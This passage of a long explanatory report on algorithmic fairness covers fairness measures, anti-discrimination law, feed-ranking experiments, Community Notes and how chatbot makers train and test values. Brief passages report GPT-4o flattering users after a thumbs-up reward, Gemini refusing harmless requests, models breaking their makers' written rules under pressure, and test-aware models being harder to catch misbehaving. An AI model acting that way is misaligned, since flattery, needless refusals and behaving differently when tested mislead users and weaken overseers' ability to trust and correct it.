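Each policy fails if the other policy's assumption is true. If the scores are accurate, the separate cut-offs admit a student from group B with 57 and reject a better student from group A with 63. If the groups are equal, the single cut-off rejects the student with 57, whose true level is 67, but admits a weaker student from group A with 66. Friedler and colleagues proved versions of both results for fairness measures in general. They also showed that no yes-or-no decision can strictly satisfy their definition of fairness, since applicants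 just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical but get opposite answers.

More data of the same kind can't show which assumption is right. The 10-point gap could be entirely real, entirely a distortion, or a real gap of 6 points plus a distortion of 4. Another million test scores would give a more precise estimate of the gap, but wouldn't show how much of it is real. The college could check the scores against students' later university marks, but those are measurements too, and prejudiced marking could have lowered them.

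*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same reasoning to reoffending. Researchers typically can't measure how many people reoffend, only how many are arrested, and uneven policing can skew arrests. They therefore have to make an assumption about the true rate.

Outside evidence can still make one assumption more believable. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African American students, which is a reason to distrust part of the gap in scores. But any such check has to assume that some other measurement is sound.

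The assumption that groups are equal can also be a moral one. A college might accept that the groups differ at 18 and still decide not to count differences caused by bad schools, and no measurement could refute that decision. The answer also depends on what the college is looking for, since the same test might be a good guide to what applicants have achieved by 18 but a poor guide to the potential they were born with.

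Both assumptions may be false. If the real gap is 6 points and the distortion is 4, the right cut-off for group B is 61, and both policies are mistaken. This mixed case seems at least as likely as the two pure ones, but a college that believes in it needs to estimate the distortion, and its data don't show how large that is.

### Fairness measures and the gap in the records

Engineers test algorithms with fairness measures, numerical checks on how a program treats different groups. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, divide these measures into two types. A measure is bias-preserving if a program that reproduced its records perfectly would always pass, and bias-transforming otherwise. They classify 13 of 20 measures from a 2018 review of the field as bias-preserving.

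Suppose a bank lent to 100 people from each of two groups, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B repaid. A perfect predictor would approve exactly the people who repaid. Its error rates would be zero for both groups, so it would pass all 13 tests while approving 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The bank could equalise the approval rates only by rejecting some people who would repay or approving some who would not.

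| People approved in A and B | People in A refused although they would repay | People in B approved although they would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 and 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 and 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 and 60 | 0 | 20 |

If the bank equalises approval rates, it will make at least 20 mistakes and can choose only who bears them. A failed loan harms the borrower as well as the bank. Wachter and colleagues generally prefer bias-transforming measures when companies make decisions about people, but they warn that blindly equalising approvals could drive more people in a disadvantaged group into bankruptcy and make inequality worse.

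A bias-preserving measure doesn't preserve the whole gap between groups when predictions are imperfect, so the label can mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A would repay a loan, compared with 40 of 100 in group B. A program that approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups, satisfies a bias-preserving measure called equalised odds. But it approves 48 + 8 = 56 people in group A and 32 + 12 = 44 in group B, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12.

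A bias-transforming measure can also leave the gap unchanged. One example is conditional demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates among people who share a chosen characteristic, such as income level. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, with 60 high earners in group A and 20 in group B, and the bank approves 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners in both groups. It then approves 48 + 12 = 60 people in group A and 16 + 24 = 40 in group B, which satisfies the measure but gives the same result as the perfect predictor.

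Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers could pick a condition that suits them. They want companies to publish the condition so that regulators and the people affected can dispute it. The most useful part of their distinction is that anyone using conditional demographic parity has to say openly that a factor such as income is an acceptable reason for a gap. A company that only compares error rates accepts every gap in its records, whatever the reason, and may not notice.

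How much this matters depends on what the records contain. Loan records show whether borrowers repaid, even if the interest rate influenced that, while hiring records show only what managers decided. If a company had hired 60 people from one group and 40 from the other, a program that chose 50 from each would again make 20 "errors", but only in the sense that it disagreed with the managers' past decisions.

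*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a real case of this kind. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications, using files from years when people had sorted them. The program discriminated against women and applicants from immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the earlier selectors had. The British Medical Journal wrote of this bias that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system", and Google later said much the same about its search results. The program would have appeared accurate if tested against the old files.

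### The case for accuracy

The best argument for having algorithms match society as it is today is that people use them to find things out. People plan their careers, spend their money and vote partly based on what they read, and they are entitled to make up their own minds about a disparity once they know it exists. A company that corrects its output for their own good makes that harder.

Changing an algorithm's output to hide a gap between groups can hide an injustice. Campaigners who want banks to lend more fairly need figures that show who gets loans. If a search engine showed as many female engineers as male ones, fewer people might ask why engineering firms employ so few women. Changing the output also leaves the cause of the gap in place. Equal loan approval rates, for instance, don't raise the wages of people who can't afford to repay.

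Another question is what the algorithm replaces. A paper on criminal justice co-written by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan notes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day. It cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that found judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

Kleinberg's team studied bail decisions, in which American judges choose whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. These decisions depend on predicting what the defendant would do if released, which makes them a good test for machine learning. But court records show only what released defendants did, not what jailed ones would have done.

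The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases almost at random. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the program picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. The lenient judge released the other 80, so their behaviour is on record, and the researchers can compare them with the strict judge's 80. The groups must be the same size because a judge who prefers to release more people will see more crime without being any worse at predicting it.

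In one simulation, following the program's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the proportion of defendants in jail, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that courts could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. These are upper estimates, and real judges can ignore a program's advice. Even so, the study is strong evidence that an algorithm trained on an unequal system need not make the system more unequal.

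Better predictions don't always narrow gaps, though. In the hiring study by Li, Raymond and Bergman, the standard program also predicted better than the recruiters, but it chose less than half the share of Black and Hispanic applicants that they did.

Kleinberg and co-authors have also argued that algorithms are easier to inspect and correct than people. A tester can give a program the same application 1,000 times and change only the name. A recruiter would notice, and may not know why he rejected someone. If the test finds a bias, the company can change the program for every future applicant, but changing the habits of hundreds of recruiters could take years. The medical school's selectors may have discriminated for a long time, but their program turned those habits into a rule that somebody could test.

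### What accuracy leaves open

Critics can accept all this and still object that the algorithm may be accurate about the wrong thing. If police arrest one group more readily, a bail algorithm that predicts arrests will reproduce that bias, and any estimate of its benefits based on the same arrest records will be biased too.

An algorithm can also be unfair to individuals even when it is accurate about their group. In 2020 the pandemic prevented schools in England from holding A-level exams, which universities use to select students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, worried that grades set by teachers would be too generous, so it used an algorithm that fitted each school's grades to its past results. As Wachter and colleagues explain, this capped the grades of excellent students at schools where earlier students had done badly. Small private schools gained, while poorer students and those from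 ethnic minorities were more likely to have their predicted grades lowered. After a public outcry, officials raised the grades in line with teachers' predictions.

Wachter and colleagues point out that the algorithm worked as designed. Ofqual needed to keep the overall distribution of grades realistic, and matching past results was a sensible way to do it. But a student who had worked hard for two years could reasonably object to a grade that depended on the results of earlier students at her school.

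The argument about inspection holds only if somebody can and will inspect the program. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many AI systems are opaque, so the people they reject can't easily tell whether they suffered discrimination. A rejected job applicant usually can't test a hiring program 1,000 times, as the company that owns it can. Staff assigned to check a program's recommendations may lack the time or skill to do more than approve them.

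However accurate the predictions are, people must also decide what to use them for. A city could use the bail program's predictions to reduce crime, jail fewer people, or do some of both. Kleinberg and his co-authors note that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequality, which a single prediction of crime leaves out. The case for accuracy is therefore strongest when an algorithm reports facts or predicts a well-measured outcome, and weak when the "outcome" is an earlier decision by people who may have been prejudiced, as at the medical school.

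### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that trains a program to find good employees and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people from immigrant backgrounds tend to be poorer and live further from work, the program will put them at a disadvantage even if they are better at the job. European Union law calls this indirect discrimination, and American law calls it disparate impact. The Dutch ruling on Meta's job ads was based on indirect discrimination.

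In the EU, someone who complains of indirect discrimination must first show a significant disparity. The company must then justify it by proving that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Britain's equality regulator says, in guidance on a law that implemented the EU rules there, that saving money alone isn't enough of a reason. The company must also show that no reasonable alternative would do less harm.

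A bank that approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another could probably justify the difference, because it has a legitimate interest in being repaid and applicants have an interest in avoiding debts they can't pay. European law therefore allows unequal approval rates if there is a good reason for them.

Wachter and colleagues read the law more ambitiously, as aiming at substantive equality, which means removing the barriers that hold some groups back and not merely applying the same rule to everyone. They think a company gives evidence against itself if it uses a bias-preserving measure where it knows of an unjustified disparity. They concede that no general duty to reduce inequality is yet established, and that courts don't expect groups to have exactly equal outcomes. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), by the same three researchers, compares European courts' reasoning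 with engineers' measures of fairness.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) says that both lawyers and computer scientists often leave their moral assumptions unstated. Non-discrimination law mostly protects listed characteristics such as sex and racial origin. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that a program could sort people into new categories that match none of these characteristics and still reinforce social inequality.

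### Disparate impact in the United States

The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Congress amended employment law to include it in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015. *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that a lender can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it needs the practice for a legitimate business interest and that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

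The federal employment regulator's rule of thumb for spotting possible cases is to divide one group's success rate by the other's and look for a result below four-fifths. The perfect predictor in the loan example would fail this test, because 40 divided by 60 is about 0.67. If the test applied to loans, the bank would have to justify its approvals, and the repayment records would probably be enough.

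On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against this approach, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It defines equality as the equal treatment of individuals, "not equal outcomes", and calls disparate-impact liability unconstitutional. It argues that any difference between groups can create a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination, which pushes companies to balance their numbers by race instead of choosing people on merit.

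This description leaves out the business defence. But a company that fears an expensive lawsuit might well adjust its numbers even if it could win, so the order's practical concern is partly justified. The order is less convincing when it treats merit as something a test can simply reveal. This assumes that what you see is what you get, which critics of a test often dispute.

The order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, review pending cases and begin repealing regulations. It also asked the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. As Baker Donelson points out, an executive order generally can't change a statute, and courts have the final say on what each law allows. But agencies can still change their own rules and choose which cases to bring.

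The effects are clearest in lending. Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* reports that three banking regulators told the institutions they supervise how they were changing fair-lending reviews to fit the order. Wipfli's *Changing disparate impact enforcement creates new compliance challenges for lenders* reports that the housing department proposed dropping its own disparate-impact rule in February 2026.

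The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further in April 2026, when it issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate impact. It reasoned that the act's text doesn't mention effects. No agency had read the act that way in nearly 50 years, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The rule took effect on 21 July.

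The same rule also limits what lenders may do to narrow a gap. Some run special credit programmes for groups that have had trouble borrowing, but according to the CFPB's page on *12 CFR Part 1002*, they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

The rule leaves some protection in place. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, notes that a lender who adopts a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race still commits intentional discrimination. The Fair Housing Act and state laws also remain in force. But proving that someone adopted a stand-in is likely to be difficult when the lender uses a data-driven algorithm, because the program can learn that people from certain postcodes repay less often without anyone at the bank having thought about race. Disparate impact was designed for unintended harm, the kind such programs are most likely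 to cause.

States and civil rights groups have resisted the change. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in a federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

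Under the CFPB's rule, a bank whose algorithm approves 60% of applicants from one racial group and 40% from another no longer has to justify that gap under federal credit law if it didn't intend to discriminate. It may still have to under the Fair Housing Act if the loans are mortgages, or under state law. In the EU, it would have to justify the gap whether the loan was for a house or a car.

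## Can an algorithm be made to serve chosen values?

A company that wants or is required to close a gap between groups can change the data a program learns from, the objective that training minimises or maximises, or the rule that turns predictions into a ranking. The makers of a language model can also change its post-training, and any company can give its users some control over the system. All of these can work, but they involve different trade-offs and fail in different ways.

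### Changing the data

In the invented example from the first section, "The nurse said that" continued with "she" 80 times in 100 and with "he" 20 times. If engineers count every "he" sentence four times, the two words carry equal weight, and the best prediction for each becomes 50%. Adding a copy of every sentence with the pronouns swapped has the same effect.

Swapping pronouns in the training text makes the model lose some true information, since most nurses are women. It also produces false sentences, such as ones about men giving birth. Balancing the pronouns doesn't remove other associations, because "nurse" still appears near other words that people use mostly about women.

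Engineers can also remove offensive text, but crude filters remove too much. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a large training set whose makers had discarded every page containing a blocklisted word. The filter had disproportionately removed pages written in African American English and pages that mentioned gay people.

A related method edits what a program has already learned from its data. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who reported the "homemaker" analogy in 2016, also found the direction in their word embeddings that separates "he" from "she", and removed it from words that should be neutral. "Nurse" was then equally close to both pronouns. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that this had removed little of the bias. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and had a program sort the corrected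 embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words. "Nurse" had moved away from "she" but was still close to words such as "receptionist" and "caregiver".

The correction had mostly removed the sign researchers used to detect the bias. Those embeddings are now outdated, but any program could keep a hidden bias if its makers test it only on the measure they corrected. Chatbots may have a similar problem, since most of the reasoning models Lee and Lai tested needed more processing to go against a common association.

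### Changing the objective

Sometimes the best remedy is to change what the algorithm predicts. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used in selecting patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs, which its maker treated as a measure of how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they and the program's maker trained a version to predict health as well as costs, the disparity fell by 84%.

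The original program had been predicting the wrong thing, so it could be corrected by changing what it predicted, without adding a preference for Black patients. This remedy requires a better measure, though, and often there isn't one.

Engineers can instead add a penalty for unequal predictions. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women click on a job ad, and a program predicts *m*% for men and *w*% for women. Its makers could train it to minimise

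(*m* − 2)² + (*w* − 1)² + λ(*m* − *w*)²

The first two terms measure error and the third penalises the predicted gap. The total is smallest when that gap is 1/(1 + 2λ) percentage points. When λ is 0, the program predicts the true gap of 1 point. When λ is 2, it predicts 1.6% for men and 1.4% for women, a gap of 0.2 points.

Both predictions are now wrong by 0.4 points, so the platform will place some ads where they earn fewer clicks. The data can't determine λ, just as they couldn't determine how much worse it is to miss harassment than to hide an innocent post. The penalty also affects only the gap between the predictions. Lambrecht and Tucker found that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so fewer women than men might see the ad even if the predictions are equal.

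### Changing the ranking

A feed can keep its predictions and change how it uses them. A basic formula is:

Score = predicted engagement + the sum of (weight × rating) over all the chosen values

The rating measures how strongly a post expresses a value. The weight sets how much the feed should favour that value, and is negative if the feed should show less of it. The table shows scores for three invented posts, with a positive weight on caring and an equal negative weight on power.

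| Post | Predicted engagement | Caring | Power | Score with weights of 0.1 and −0.1 | Score with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's boast about crushing the opposition | 8 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| An actor's holiday photographs | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| A call for volunteers after a flood | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5.6 | 8.0 |

The larger weights reverse the order, while the smaller ones leave it the same as ranking by engagement alone. The call for volunteers overtakes the boast only when the weights exceed about 0.27. A company could therefore truthfully say that its feed takes caring into account and still set the weight too low to change the order. With the larger weights, the top post's predicted engagement falls from 8 to 5.

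People who write posts will also adapt. If the politician adds a few lines about praying for struggling families, and this raises the caring rating from 0 to 6, the boast scores 8.5 and returns to the top. Anyone can raise their rating this way without helping people, because the rating measures what a post expresses.

### Nineteen sliders

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed to serve chosen values, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as caring and equality near each other and values that tend to conflict, such as caring and power, on opposite sides.

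| Group | Values, as users saw them |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance |

The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o definitions of the values, two worked examples, and the text, pictures and links of each post. The model rated each post on every value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). Its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a typical human rater's differed by 1.07. The model did as well as a person, but people disagree quite a lot about which values a post expresses.

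Weights ran from −1 to 1. The score left out predicted engagement because all the posts came from users' own X feeds, which had already selected them for engagement. The researchers note that engagement could be added as another weighted term.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and were asked which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 90% for connection to nature but 47% for respect, meaning not upsetting other people.

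In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. The method changes feeds in the direction people ask for, but people find the result harder to see when they ask for several things at once.

Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the order of the new feeds had almost nothing in common with X's order (average correlation 0.06). X's order was strongest on pleasure and novelty. The new feeds gained far more posts about caring, equality and similar values than about achievement or wealth. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because each person used the sliders in a single session and the main task was to recognise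 the new feed, not to say which feed they preferred.

### Turning down hostility

A more practical test is whether a new ranking changes people in daily life. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded, so the researchers did not need X's permission.

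In the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), a language model checked each political post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated posts that showed at least four as hostile. After three days without changes, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants whose hostile posts were moved down could still scroll to them. "We didn't remove anything," one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern Global News, because removal might raise concerns about censorship.

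Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. After a week, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more hostile posts felt 2.48 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. The effect is small, but the researchers compare it with about three years of change in American attitudes.

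The experiment had no significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. So a company might be able to make this change at little commercial cost, though a larger study could find a small effect. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. It is also unclear how long the warmer feelings lasted, because that survey took place the day after the experiment.

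The experiment succeeded where switching to a chronological feed had failed in earlier studies. A chronological feed changes many things at once, while the experiment targeted a specific kind of post. But targeting requires a judgement about what counts as hostile. An angry post about a party's treatment of a minority might express distrust, partisan animosity and opposition to compromise, and still be justified. Pushing such posts down may reduce hostility but also protect the status quo. Requiring four of the eight signs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

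### Approval from both sides

A company can avoid judging posts itself by promoting what opposing groups both approve of. The largest working example is Community Notes on X, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that until February 2022, a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. A large enough group of allies could therefore get a note published on their own. The system is now based on agreement between people who usually disagree.

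Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the core formula:

Predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The first two terms are a general baseline and the rater's generosity. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line. The program works out these positions from who tends to agree with whom, and they largely match the political left and right. When the rater and note are on the same side, the product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is positive, so it accounts for support that comes from taking sides. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness to people in general. X publishes a note only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

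Suppose there are nine raters at −1 for every one at +1, and the baseline and generosity add up to 0.4 for every rater. Then *i*ₙ is the midpoint of the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.4.

| Note | Average rating at −1 | Average rating at +1 | Average over all raters | Helpfulness (*i*ₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with one side | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Popular with both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

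A plain average puts the first note ahead, while the formula passes only the second.

The formula is also slow. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that each note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings that pull its helpfulness towards zero. After *k* real ratings, the second note's helpfulness is 0.45 × *k*/(*k* + 9), so it needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40. This stops a few friends from getting a note published, but many good notes never get enough ratings. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Meta, which adapted the system, has published 6%.

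The delay matters because notes reduce sharing once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted blend of posts that had spread in the same way but never got one. After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6%, because most of the sharing had already happened. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, a 2025 review, mentions evidence that notes also draw angrier replies to the misleading posts.

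The switch to cross-group approval may also have changed the raters. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the switch and found that raters divided less neatly into two opposing camps afterward, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. One possible reason is that users earn the right to write notes when their ratings match the crowd's eventual judgment, and spotting a flaw in a note takes less work than checking its sources. The study can't separate the effect of the formula from that of other changes on the platform in 2022.

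Raters can also cheat. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. Laprevotte also cites research showing that accounts can gain influence by pretending to agree with the other side.

Another weakness is that the formula measures only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those near neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. Others may have had support from both left and right that didn't count because the supporters had similar views of institutions.

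Requiring cross-group approval gives each side something close to a veto. According to *Community Notes* (2025), one report on election misinformation found that 74% of accurate notes never got enough agreement to appear. If one group denies a wrong done to another, a true note about it may stay hidden even if the evidence for it is strong. The method protects a minority of raters from a partisan majority, but it favours claims that both sides already accept.

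A feed can apply the same idea to ordinary posts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this and four other rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. In the cross-party ranking, a language model predicted which political posts both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, and the feed showed those instead of other political posts.

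Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own. Only two rankings had a statistically significant effect alone: one that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones, and one that added news from reliable sources. The cross-party ranking had an estimated effect in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

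On average, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that got extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that changed every user's feed might produce larger effects.

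### Teaching a language model to behave

Chatbot makers build values in during post-training, since a chatbot has no list of posts to reorder. In one method, the chatbot writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people will pick. If it scores one answer 2 and another 1, a common formula puts the chance that a person prefers the first at 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. The engineers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

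Training a model on human ratings can teach it things that nobody knows how to write down, such as tact, but it needs many paid raters, and it teaches the model to please them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. People like agreeable answers, so the model learned to give answers that scored well rather than the ones OpenAI wanted.

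Another method starts from written principles. In an early version, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a list of principles. A model then judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these judgements replaced many of the human ratings. More recently, Anthropic has described training its model Claude on invented documents that reflect its principles, on examples of good answers to difficult questions, and on varied tasks with rewards.

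Written principles are easier for outsiders to read and dispute than thousands of ratings, and companies can invite the public to help write them. But general principles still need interpreting. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic mostly prefers cultivating a model's judgement to giving it clear rules. Rules make it easier to predict and check what a model will do, but a model that uses judgement can better handle cases that nobody foresaw.

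### Do models keep to the principles?

OpenAI publishes its principles in a document called the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports the company's own test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 points in the document. One prompt sets up a chatbot that may reply only with a single haiku, and a user then asks it for three. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers.

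GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, so compliance rose after GPT-4o but levelled off among the GPT-5 models. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the scoring doesn't weight prompts by importance or by how common such requests are in real use. The prompts are also simple, everyday ones, not attempts to trick the model. Part of the improvement may come from changes to the document since OpenAI trained the older models.

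Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, ran tests from outside the companies to see whether models followed the companies' written rules. They wrote four prompts for each rule, the last of which pressed the model to break it. GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict rules that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of the strict rules in Anthropic's document.

The two results for GPT-4o conflict less than they seem to. The outside test added pressure, and this figure covers only strict rules. The test also left out rules about prohibited content, which models tend to follow. Scores depend on the judge too. Rhodes and Singer used Claude Opus 4.5, and when they tried two other judges, a model's overall score changed by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

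Rhodes and Singer also found no clear sign that models follow their own maker's document better than a competitor's, after adjusting for how demanding each document is. Perhaps much of what the tests measure is general good behaviour that all the companies train for, and each document's wording matters less than the companies hope.

An earlier comparison, *SpecEval* (2025), found a gap of nearly 20% between companies in how consistently their models followed their company's guidelines. Outsiders still find it hard to judge how far a company has succeeded. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that some promised behaviours have no obvious test, and that a single incident may or may not indicate a wider problem. Models that are better at recognising tests may also be harder to catch misbehaving.

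### The wrong people in the picture

A well-known failure to make an algorithm serve chosen values came in February 2024. Users of Google's chatbot Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers and for popes produced similar errors. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people within days and began to restore the feature that August.

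Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave two causes. First, the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of a football player or someone walking a dog probably don't want only one type of person. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

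Google's aim was reasonable for the dog walker, who could be anyone, but the instruction that corrected a stereotype there also produced historically inaccurate soldiers. Gemini needed a way to distinguish the two kinds of request. A better instruction might be to vary people's appearance unless the request refers to a particular time, place or person. Some cases would still be hard, such as "a surgeon in 1950", for which a mostly white and male result would be accurate in many countries.

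The case shows that companies need to test a correction on requests where it should have no effect. It doesn't show that they should leave their models uncorrected. An image generator that only copies its training pictures can also mislead people, as the evidence on age and gender suggests.

### Handing the controls to users

A company can also let users set the values themselves, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did with their sliders. This avoids imposing one set of values on everybody, but few people use such controls. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, say this is because the controls take effort and users can't easily tell whether a button like "not interested" has done anything. People also forget their settings, while every new click pulls the feed back towards their habits.

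Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that tries to solve this by asking brief questions as people watch. Someone who watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one might get a suggestion to avoid such clips. Compass then adds and removes videos, and imitates the user's viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own algorithm.

Barua and colleagues tested it for ten days with 15 people, some of whom had a version that waited for them to act. People with the full version adjusted their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. Videos they had said they wanted made up 49.3% of their feeds, compared with 20.3% for the others. The sample is tiny, but the difference in use is so large that prompting people probably helps.

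User controls leave other problems unsolved. Many people would choose to see less of their political opponents, as in the experiment by Milli and colleagues. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can mute a value, but somebody has to choose the limit. Controls also don't help people whom an algorithm has left out, such as a woman who never sees a job ad and so doesn't know there is a setting to change.

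### How much can design achieve?

Many engineers treat this as a design problem. They would state the aim, measure it, add it to the system and test the result. The hospital program supports this approach, because a better target removed most of a serious disparity. So does the experiment on hostile posts, where a fairly simple change had a measurable effect within a week. The approach works best where people largely agree on the aim and can measure it independently of the algorithm.

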